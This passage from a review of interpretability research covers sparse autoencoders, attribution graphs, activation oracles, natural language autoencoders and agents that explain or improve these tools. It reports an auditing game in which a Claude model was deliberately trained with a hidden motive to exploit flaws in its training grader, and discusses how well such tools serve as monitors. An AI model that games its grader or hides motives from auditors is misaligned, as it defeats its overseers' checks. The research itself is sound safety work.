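where α is the latent's old strength and α′ its new one. Some circuits also include the error term as a node. If much of the effect passes through that node, the researcher knows where the explanation is incomplete but still has no description of what is missing.

Attribution graphs estimate many of these effects at once. The nodes are the latents active on one input. Each link is a derivative, which measures how much a latent's score would change if an earlier latent's strength changed slightly. In a TopK SAE, however, a slight change can alter which latents are active. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49, so the SAE keeps the top two. Switching off an earlier latent lowers the second latent's score from 0.50 to 0.48. The second latent now misses the cutoff, so its strength falls to 0, while the third latent's strength rises from 0 to 0.49. The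 graph treats the selection as fixed, so it predicts only that the second latent's strength falls to 0.48.

Li calls a latent's distance from the cutoff its margin, and measured how often interventions push latents across the cutoff. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, switching off one latent changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in strengths. For one pair, the attribution graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li then built a graph that selects the latents again after adding the predicted changes, and the error fell to 0.121.

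In Li's test on one pair of SAEs, the more accurate graph was worse at predicting the language model's behavior, measured by its preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. The latents that switched on or off added up to a larger change than the change in the model's activations. In the three-latent example, too, the activations may have barely changed while the strengths of two latents changed by about half a unit. Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the SAE's cutoff rather than from the network. In a pair of SAEs with no such cutoff, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

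Li also trained SAEs on the same data with different random starting values and transferred attribution graphs between them. The graphs lost much of their content when Li counted only each SAE's own active latents. The lost content was on latents just below the activation cutoff, so some of the apparent disagreement between training runs may come from small differences in activation. All of these SAEs are for models with at most 160 million parameters, and the figures could differ for larger ones.

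### Tools that turn activations into words

Other tools, such as activation oracles, don't use a dictionary. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) calls this "black-box interpretability" because the oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer. The oracle's confidence is also a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

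A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single point in a text and writes a few paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activations. Training has two stages:

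1. Another language model reads snippets of text and writes down what a model would need to keep track of to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activations, and the reconstructor turns each one back into numbers. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a small reconstruction error more likely, and the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from readable English.

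The reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60% to 80% after the second. Li's SAEs explained more, though the models were different.

Some of the descriptions reflect information that the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "rabbit" to complete a rhyme about a man grabbing a carrot, and the NLA's description mentioned rabbits before the model began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about a mouse, then converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between them to the model's own activations made the model switch to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

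NLAs are built on the assumption that a text good enough to reconstruct the activations also describes them truthfully. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) disagree, arguing that a description can single out an activation while being wrong about what it does. Mistakes in NLA descriptions support their argument. For example, a description produced for a passage about Korean royal records named a specific historical source that the passage never mentioned. The description had the right topic, which helps the reconstructor, and the invented detail seems to do little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about broad themes and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more reliable.

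*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one published natural language autoencoder (NLA), using the NLA's own reconstructor to score descriptions. Correct descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they scored higher only 60.2% of the time when compared with copies of themselves in which one claim had been made false. The second result comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is not clearly better than chance. It also covers only claims about the text, which anyone could check by reading the text, and claims about the model's reasoning would be harder to judge.

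Squared error can also give the same score to descriptions with different meanings. Suppose one description means that a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and another means that it is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise equally likely to be 2 or −2. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, but the first description rules out 0 and the second makes it likely. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore train the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that a description allows. They report that this slows the growth of false claims.

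More training does not reliably help either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on an 8-billion-parameter model and tested them during training. Every score rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at mentioning the technique behind the model's answer to a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details contribute little to reconstruction, so other material replaces them.

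Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA describes what the activations contain at one point, and cannot show the geometry of representations, how they combine across layers or which algorithm the model runs. At the word "Tuesday", an NLA could output "Tuesday, a weekday, probably in a schedule", but the description would not include a circle or a turn of 51.4 degrees. Unlike an SAE, an NLA may be able to read information that is not stored along straight directions, but its output still only describes content.

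### Why one test found a gain and another found none

Two studies from 2026 tested whether these tools help an agent and reached opposite results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an auditing game, in which an agent investigates a model that researchers have trained to have a secret. *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, asked agents to predict how ordinary models would respond to edited prompts.

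| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model under study | A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive | Two public models, with no planted behaviour |
| The agent's task | Find the motive behind many odd behaviours | Judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change a given behaviour |
| What the agent could do | Talk to the model and use the tools repeatedly | Read one conversation and call a tool up to five times |
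| Tools | NLAs, SAEs | Activation oracles, NLAs, SAEs |
| Result | A clear gain from NLAs, none from SAEs | No gain from any tool |

The hidden motive in the auditing game was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded the model during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% for agents without NLAs. This is a large relative gain, but the agents still failed in most attempts. NLAs helped them connect a behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to the idea of a flawed grader, but did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

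Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviours that arise naturally. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was given a short function called randomNum and answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced that to 1 in 30, so the names were causing the mistake. The predicting agent received the conversation and the proposed edit, and gave the probability that the edit would make a large difference.

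The researchers scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Across 1,294 claims about Gemma, giving the agent a tool changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Agents built on models from two other companies did no better. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and his three co-authors had all helped develop NLAs, so the result was not caused by outsiders choosing poor tools.

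The type of answer required probably explains most of the difference. Training a secret into a model leaves unusual content in its activations. If a conversation about omelettes produces descriptions that mention flawed graders, an agent can notice that the idea appears nowhere in the text. In the randomNum case, the cause is already visible, but the agent needs to connect the parameter names to the mistake, and the tools rarely supply that connection. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of a causal link in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

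NLAs might still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against the four cases in the NLA paper where the tool had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The auditing game remains the better evidence for NLAs, because agents without them almost always failed it.

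Neither study shows whether the tools could help with ordinary behaviour if researchers used them differently. Karvonen and colleagues did not let agents steer the model or patch its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents were supposed to predict. The causal link might be present in the activations in a form that current tools miss, or exist only in the network's weights.

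### When every tool shares an assumption

An agent with several tools can use one to catch another's errors when the tools fail for different reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some of their NLA's findings with attribution graphs, and found that its descriptions generally agreed strongly with SAE latents. But SAEs, activation oracles and NLAs all start from activations at chosen points, and the attribution graphs were built from latents. If the explanation lies in how activations at different points relate, the tools' results can agree and all omit it.

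The weekday circle shows how this could happen. The SAE has an active latent for Tuesday, the NLA writes "Tuesday", and the attribution graph links the latent to a later one for Friday. All three results are correct, but none of them reveals the circle. The SAE's reconstruction error doesn't reveal it either, because it is close to zero. If the error were large, the agent would know that something was missing, but not whether the representation was curved or the dictionary was too small.

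Better confidence estimates would not solve this. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that asking an oracle the same question twenty times and measuring how often its answers agree gives a fairly good estimate of whether a free-text answer is right. That helps an agent choose between answers to its question, but not discover that it should have asked a different one. Oracles can also be consistently wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that failed to name a hidden concept, usually giving confident wrong answers, even though a simple probe could detect the concept inside the oracles themselves.

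None of these tools indicates when its underlying assumption is false. Karvonen and colleagues could tell that their tools were missing the causal links only because they had already run the edited prompts and seen how each model responded.

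## Agents that look for explanations with a fixed set of tools

The easiest way to check an interpretability agent is to give it problems with known answers. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 small functions for this purpose. Some do arithmetic, some rearrange strings of letters, and others score words by how closely they relate to a topic. The early MIT agent that compared cars with planes and boats was working on a problem of this kind. It could not look inside a function, so it had to choose inputs, read the outputs and describe what the function did.

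One function fell from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input rose, with the middle of the drop at 5.7. An agent built on GPT-4 tested it on every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the drop occurred between −6 and 0. The agent ran a good experiment and misread the result. Agents built on much newer models still make this kind of mistake.

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Some agents also had to write code that reproduced a function, and Schwettmann and colleagues tested the code by running it. They tested descriptions by having another language model pick which of three examples fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The choice of test made a large difference. On string functions, the GPT-4 agent passed 23% of the time with its code and 82% with its descriptions.

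Many failures came from searching too narrowly. Agents tended to begin with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. When the researchers supplied ten starting words, two of them relevant, the GPT-4 agent's success on topic functions rose from 56% to 89%. GPT-4 also reached 89% when it had the ten words but could not run its own experiments.

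### Labelling latents and finding them

By 2026 agents could work with the internals of language models, usually SAE latents. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system with one loop that finds latents and another that explains them.

The finding loop starts from labelled groups of prompts, such as Spanish text and text in other languages. It records how strongly every latent responds to every prompt, then tests which latents respond more to one group than to the rest. It discards latents whose difference is statistically detectable but tiny. A language model screens the remaining candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them.

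The explaining loop proposes a description of one latent. The agent then writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, scores the description on seven measures, and revises it to improve on the measures where it scored worst. In one case, the first description was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised versions all mentioned informal French, which was the main thing that activated the latent.

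Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each first description with up to four revisions and counted how often a revision ranked first. This happened for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time, because four of the five are revisions. The agent also used the seven measures to decide what to revise, so this was not a held-out test. The French case suggests that revision can help, but we can't tell from the win rates how often it does.

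The same finding loop also worked on the raw neurons of a network whose weights are mostly zero, where it recovered neurons that people had identified by hand. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando themselves made the switch to neurons, and the agent ran the same statistics on a different list of numbers.

Two other systems allow richer labels for the same units. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a neuron several descriptions when it responds to several things. Revising those descriptions raised their correlation with the real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent describes both the text that activates a latent and the words that the latent makes more likely. For example, a latent might respond to cats but promote words such as "cute". The two descriptions differed in meaning for 71% of the latents where both were reliable,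 so a label based only on the activating text could easily mislead someone who wants to steer the model.

This second agent also saved notes on revisions that had worked. With the notes, the share of new latents it explained to the required standard rose from 58% to 92%. The notes improved how the agent used its tools but did not change the SAE.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, turned the labelling task round. They gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and had them find the best latent for it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a public Google model. The agent writes texts, up to 64 at a time, and a tool either lists the most active latents or measures the ones the agent names. After as many rounds as it likes, the agent submits one latent. There were 20 concepts, and each submission received three scores:

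Rank = 100 × 2rₑ / (r + rₑ)

Activation = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × (T − T₀) / 4

Here r is the latent's average rank among all latents by activation on texts about the concept, and rₑ is the same figure for a reference latent that experts chose. AUROC measures how reliably the latent responds more to texts about the concept than to control texts. T is a rating from 0 to 4 of how strongly the concept appears in the model's output when the latent steers it. T₀ is the higher of the ratings without steering and with a random direction. Negative results count as zero.

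| Latents chosen by | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 (best average of ten agents) | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (best rank) | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 (best steering) | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding latents that respond to the right texts, but much worse at finding ones that change what the model writes. However, the average score partly measures agreement with the experts. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a latent that separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.8 against 85.0). The latent still averaged only 64.2, against 95.0 for the reference, because its typical position in the ordering was about 49 times further down. Whether that makes it a worse latent depends on its intended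 use.

Some agents designed good experiments but did not always act on the results. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent for cats and found one that scored about 33 on sentences about the animal. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44, realised that the latent was responding to the letters "cat", and rejected it. But when the same model was looking for a latent for Portuguese, it wrote a matching pair of sentences in Portuguese and English, then submitted a latent that responded more to the English sentence. GLM-5.2 was looking for a latent for clinical symptoms, got a strong response to a medical history that contained none, and dismissed the response as negligible.

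### Circuits that experts have already explained

Latents have no official explanations, but researchers have published detailed accounts of some circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce six of these accounts. For each circuit, the agent received a list of the parts and had to work out what each one did. Most parts were attention heads, and a few were MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers.

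| Task | Model | Parts | Roles named by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choose a larger number | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Name the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which item is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

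The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one part at a time. It could view a head's attention pattern, patch activations, or use the logit lens, which converts activations midway through a model into predictions of the next word. In each round, it read its latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a part. Claude then grouped the parts by role. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 a fixed set of results from the same tools and had it write its descriptions in one pass.

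Another model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the experts' roles for that circuit. By this measure, the agent and the one-pass baseline both came fairly close to the experts, but neither agreed with them consistently, and the agent did no better overall than the baseline. GPT-5 chose from a short list of roles. The number task had only two, so guessing would be right about half the time.

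Haklay and colleagues argue that even a high score would be weak evidence, partly because the experts can be wrong. The published account of the Pythia circuit describes one head as a "previous-token" head, which attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The agent would still have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label, even though that label is doubtful.

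The agent may also have read the answer during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit, it listed individual heads and their roles without running an experiment. During the analysis, it had never mentioned recognising the task, had mostly avoided the published terminology, and had made mistakes, so readers would have had little reason to suspect recall. Claude could also guess a plausible mechanism for the box task, although it did not appear to have memorised that paper. Researchers have fully described only a few circuits, and similar roles recur in them, so an informed guess will often be close.

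To find out how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that both systems received for the Mary and John task:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell substantially only when α exceeded 0.7. The fall is good evidence that the systems were not relying on memory alone, but the stable accuracy at lower values is harder to interpret. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.7, the systems would see about 0.27 for "Mary" and about 0.63 for a random word. If the random word differs from prompt to prompt, a careful reader could still notice that the correct name keeps appearing. A system that already knew the answer would do equally well, so the stable accuracy doesn't show whether the systems read the data or remembered the answer.

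A score based on final descriptions also gives no credit for good research. The agent wrote new prompts to test whether its hypotheses generalised, for instance by replacing Mary and John with a company and its client. The baseline could not do this but scored about the same.

### Swapping heads to test an agent's groups

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that does not need the experts' descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's predictions. One set of weights in a head, KQ, determines which words it attends to, and another, OV, determines what information it passes on. They swap each set separately and average the effects:

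distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD from swapping KQ + √JSD from swapping OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's predictions change and is 0 if they do not. The silhouette score uses these distances to measure whether the agent grouped similar heads together. If a is a head's average distance from the rest of its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, and a head closer to another group than to its own scores below zero.

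Haklay and colleagues applied this to every task except the number task. Random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, and the baseline's were similar. For the acronym circuit, the best run of each system reached 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts, but each was the best of 15 groupings of only eight heads, so luck could have played a large part. In four of the five tasks, groups with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' groups. The exception was the Pythia circuit, which contains the doubtful previous-token head.

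The measure covers only the grouping, so an agent could exchange the descriptions of two groups and keep its score. Swapping two heads that do the same job might also do damage, if the model encodes their inputs differently. A low score, such as the 0.02 for the experts' groups on the colour task, could therefore mean that the groups are wrong, that the swap is too crude, or that whole heads are poor units for explaining that behaviour.

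### Circuits with no published answer to remember

Another way to rule out recall is to use networks that no paper has explained. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers from an earlier collection that each implement a short program. A compiler turns each program into a network, and further training makes the weights look more natural while keeping each step in its assigned component. Khan and colleagues could therefore label all 163 components from the programs.

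One of these networks reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, ½, ⅓. An MLP in the first layer marks each letter as 0 or 1, here 0, 1, 0, and a head in the second layer averages the marks up to the current position. An agent sees which components matter and five input-output examples. It has to give each component one of five role tags, describe what the component does, and work out the overall task.

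For each component, the agent observes activations, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening, with up to three attempts. The agents built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 74% to 79% of the tags right, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common tag. Their descriptions scored 0.46 to 0.59 out of 1, and they identified the task in 63% to 83% of cases. Their hypotheses usually followed from their observations, but they had more trouble with testing. For example, GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

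Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the networks without prescribing these steps. It identified the task 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did with the same model, but ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Barez and colleagues note that interpretability agents can rely on behaviour alone. Here, behaviour was enough to identify the task but not to establish how the network performed it.

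The results were different on a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one, although Gemini had described the small networks best. Gemini often treated a correlation between a component's activations and the answer as evidence that the component caused the answer. One circuit is too little to rank the models, but the results suggest that scores on compiled programs may not predict performance on ordinary language models.

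### A mechanism that the supplied tools cannot state

In all of these studies, people chose the units before the agent started. The tools were not always strictly limited. The agents of Khan and colleagues could write any code they wanted, but they still had to assign a role to each listed component, just as the agents of Tan and colleagues had to submit a latent. An agent that noticed the units were wrong could not have reported this in its answer. Success therefore shows that an agent can search within the set of units it is given.

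A harder test would use a network whose builders know how it works, but whose mechanism can't be described briefly in the units the agent is given. For example, the network could be given one of 40 invented symbols, which have a secret circular order, and a number of steps from 0 to 39. It would output the symbol that many steps further around the circle. Like the network that handles weekdays, described earlier, it would store the symbols on a circle and rotate it. An explanation made of links between latents would then need 1,600 entries, one for each combination of symbol and number of steps.

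The test could work like this:

1. The agent gets tools for labelling latents and tracing links between them, and may examine 200 of the 1,600 combinations.
2. It then predicts what the network will output after the researchers edit its activations, including on combinations the agent has not seen. Predicting ordinary outputs would be too easy, because the agent could work out the order of the symbols without looking inside.
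3. A second agent does the same with an extra tool that fits circles to activations. If only the second agent succeeds, the first probably lacked the idea of a circle rather than the skill to run experiments.
4. Both agents also face networks that latents explain perfectly well, so that an agent cannot do well by always announcing new units.

Circles are already well known in interpretability, so an agent that proposed one might be remembering a paper, just as Claude could recall the Mary and John circuit. A more convincing example would need a less familiar structure. Experts would also have to try the supplied tools first, in case there is a short explanation in the old units.

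Khan and colleagues' networks come closest to this test because their builders know the mechanism. However, each step of the program is implemented in a component that the agent can name. *FIND* hides the internals of its functions completely. The other benchmarks Khan and colleagues review mostly test whether a method can locate a circuit. Tan and colleagues leave open-ended hypotheses, where no concept is supplied in advance, to future work.

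## Agents that modify methods or borrow them from other fields

The agents in those studies used tools that people had built for them. In 2026 researchers also let agents rewrite the tools, and some of the new versions scored better than the originals. Whether this counts as inventing a method depends on what the agent changed, which can be anything from one setting to the terms of the explanation:

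| Degree of novelty | What the agent changes | Example for an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | A number or option that the existing code already offers | Raise k, the number of latents that can be active at once |
| Recombining | The way in which the field's known parts fit together | Train one SAE design with the loss from another |
| Importing | A part of the method, using a procedure from another field | Calculate the latents' strengths with an algorithm from signal processing |
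| New unit of analysis | The terms in which people write the explanation | Describe the weekdays by a circle and a rotation instead of seven latents |

Tuning, recombining and importing methods can improve the tools for a basis that people already use, but only a new unit of analysis enlarges the hypothesis space. The scale ranks kinds of change, not their usefulness, and even tuning can have a large effect. In the earlier experiment with 128 artificial features, the choice of k alone determined whether an SAE recovered most of them.

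### An overnight run on artificial activations

Researchers need to know the true features to tell whether a change to an SAE has improved it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides known features by using artificial activations. It has 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, a program picks about 34 features on average, gives each one a strength and adds them up. There are 21 times as many features as dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

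The program also includes other difficulties researchers expect in real networks. About two-thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent, "dog", is present. Features with the same parent exclude one another, and some features tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

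Two scores compare an SAE with the true features. F1 measures whether the latents are active at the right times. Suppose a latent is active on 100 samples, its feature is present in 90 of those, and the feature is present in 120 samples altogether. The latent's precision is 90/100 = 0.9 and its recall is 90/120 = 0.75, so

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

The other score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. It pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the pairs' cosine similarities, so a perfect SAE would score 1.

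The best design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of 0.88. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that smaller groups of its latents, such as the first 128 or the first 512, each reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the remaining latents. This pushes common, general concepts into the early latents. Probes trained on the correct labels, which SAE training doesn't use, reached an F1 of 0.974.

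In March 2026, one of the benchmark's creators asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve on the SAE's score and left it running overnight. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a simple setup in which a loop repeatedly prompted Claude to follow the instructions in a task file. In each round, Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes. The researcher occasionally edited the list of ideas in the task file.

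F1 had risen to 0.95 by morning, and it reached 0.97 within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes produced the improvement:

| Change | Where the idea came from | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Start training with a high k and lower it gradually | An option in the researcher's code, which Claude tried unprompted | Tuning |
| Stop the middle Matryoshka levels from altering the latents of smaller levels | An option in the researcher's code, which the researcher had hinted at | Tuning |
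| Sort the latents by how often they are active before forming the levels | The researcher; Claude wrote the code | Recombining, by the researcher |
| Give slightly more weight to samples that the SAE copies badly | Claude, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts | Recombining |
| Correct the latents' strengths once before the final selection | Claude, from a 2010 paper on sparse coding | Importing |

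Claude found the idea of giving extra weight to badly copied samples in a paper that used it for something else, but that paper was also about SAEs, so the idea didn't come from another field. The extra weight helped very little. The correction from 2010 added a few percentage points and has the best claim to novelty.

### The borrowed algorithm, step by step

Sparse coding is the problem of reproducing a signal as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, each scaled by a strength. A standard method, ISTA, starts with rough strengths, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error in the copy and shrinks them all towards zero so that few remain. It can take many rounds to reach a good answer. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a neural network, LISTA ("learned ISTA"), to imitate this process in a fixed number of layers. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), 10 to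 20 layers can match the quality of more than 100 rounds of a faster version of ISTA.

An ordinary SAE calculates all its strengths in a single pass, which causes mistakes when directions overlap, because a latent also responds to its neighbours' concepts. Claude's encoder makes one correction. Suppose two latents have the directions φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and only the first concept is present, with strength 1, so the activations are (1, 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the encoder scores each latent by multiplying the activations by that latent's direction, and that a latent is active if its score is above 0.5.

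1. Encode. The scores are 1 for latent 1 and 0.6 for latent 2. Both are above 0.5, so latent 2 is active by mistake.
2. Subtract the reconstruction. The copy is 1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48). Subtracting it from the activations leaves (−0.36, −0.48).
3. Correct. The encoder scores this remainder in the same way, which gives −0.36 and −0.6. It multiplies these by 0.3 and adds them to the old scores, which become 0.89 and 0.42.
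4. Select again. Only latent 1 is still above 0.5.

If both concepts were present with strength 1, the overlap would raise both initial scores to 1.6, and the correction would lower them to 1.31. The weight of 0.3 is a compromise, because a weight of 1 would reduce latent 2 to exactly 0 in the first case but would also reduce latent 1 to 0.64.

Gregor and LeCun's 2010 network learned to find strengths for a dictionary that was already fixed, and each layer could have its own weights. Claude instead trained the dictionary and the encoder together, used the same encoder weights for both passes, and stopped after one correction. When Claude and the researcher later tried more than three corrections, or separate weights for each correction, the copies improved but the latents matched the true features less well.

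Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same pattern in another design, the matching pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It copied activations more accurately than any other design they tested but scored poorly on F1 and MCC. When they increased the overlap between features, its copies became even more accurate, but its latents got worse. A flexible encoder can apparently use accidental overlaps to copy activations without finding the features that produced them.

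Extra corrections may have failed simply because of a coding error. In the code outline that accompanies the post, the second correction subtracts the new copy from what remained after the first, instead of from the original activations, so the signal is removed twice. If Claude's full program did this too, the failure of longer versions is weak evidence about the algorithm. The error would not affect the version with one correction.

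A commenter on the post had given the same task two weeks earlier to Claude agents, whose different solution reached an F1 score of 0.989. Their method does not change the training. Instead, it switches off active latents that the copy does not need. For each latent, it removes the latent's contribution from the copy and measures how far the resulting error points in the latent's direction. In the example above, this gives 0.64 for latent 1 and 0 for latent 2, so the method switches off latent 2. A correction with a weight of 1 produces the same numbers. Two separate runs therefore arrived at closely related ideas, which suggests that the single pass was a weak point on this benchmark.

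### Does the improvement carry over to language models?

Claude developed and tested its changes on the same set of artificial features, so the rise to 0.97 is not a held-out result. The researcher suspected that Claude had overfit the SAE to this set and planned to build other sets with different properties.

An F1 of 0.97 means the latents are active at almost exactly the right times, but an MCC of 0.84 is what you would get if every latent pointed about 33 degrees away from its feature. The researcher estimated that 4,096 latents could not reach an MCC much above 0.87 even with perfect strengths, because there are too few latents for the number of features. Such an SAE would be very good at detecting a concept but less reliable for steering with it.

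The researcher's early trials on language models were discouraging. A correction with a weight of 0.3 seemed to break the SAEs, and any effect of smaller weights was hard to tell from noise. The trials used SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, and its scores could conflict. For example, TPP might rise while SCR fell. With both tests, latents are switched off. TPP measures whether this damages one classifier and spares related ones, and SCR measures whether it removes a known bias from a classifier.

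That disagreement now looks uninformative. Chanin (2026) audited these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends against using either TPP or SCR. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. The most reliable alternative trains simple classifiers on a few latents at a time, across 113 datasets. Even that test did not reliably distinguish between variants of a single design, and Claude's changes are all of this kind. The researcher estimated that testing a single change properly would cost $1,000 or more.

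Later work has tested related encoders. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) summarises experiments by Sun and colleagues in which extra ISTA steps improved the copies but barely changed how well simple classifiers could use the latents. As on artificial data, matching pursuit SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B made better copies, but classifiers did worse with their latents. No test of Claude's exact encoder seems to have appeared by October 2026, but these results give little reason to expect a large gain.

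### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

A probe can be useful even if it teaches us nothing about how the network works. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set out to build probes that could recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They started with an attention probe, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a value and a weight, then takes the weighted average of the values. It did well on short prompts but missed 88% of attacks in very long ones.

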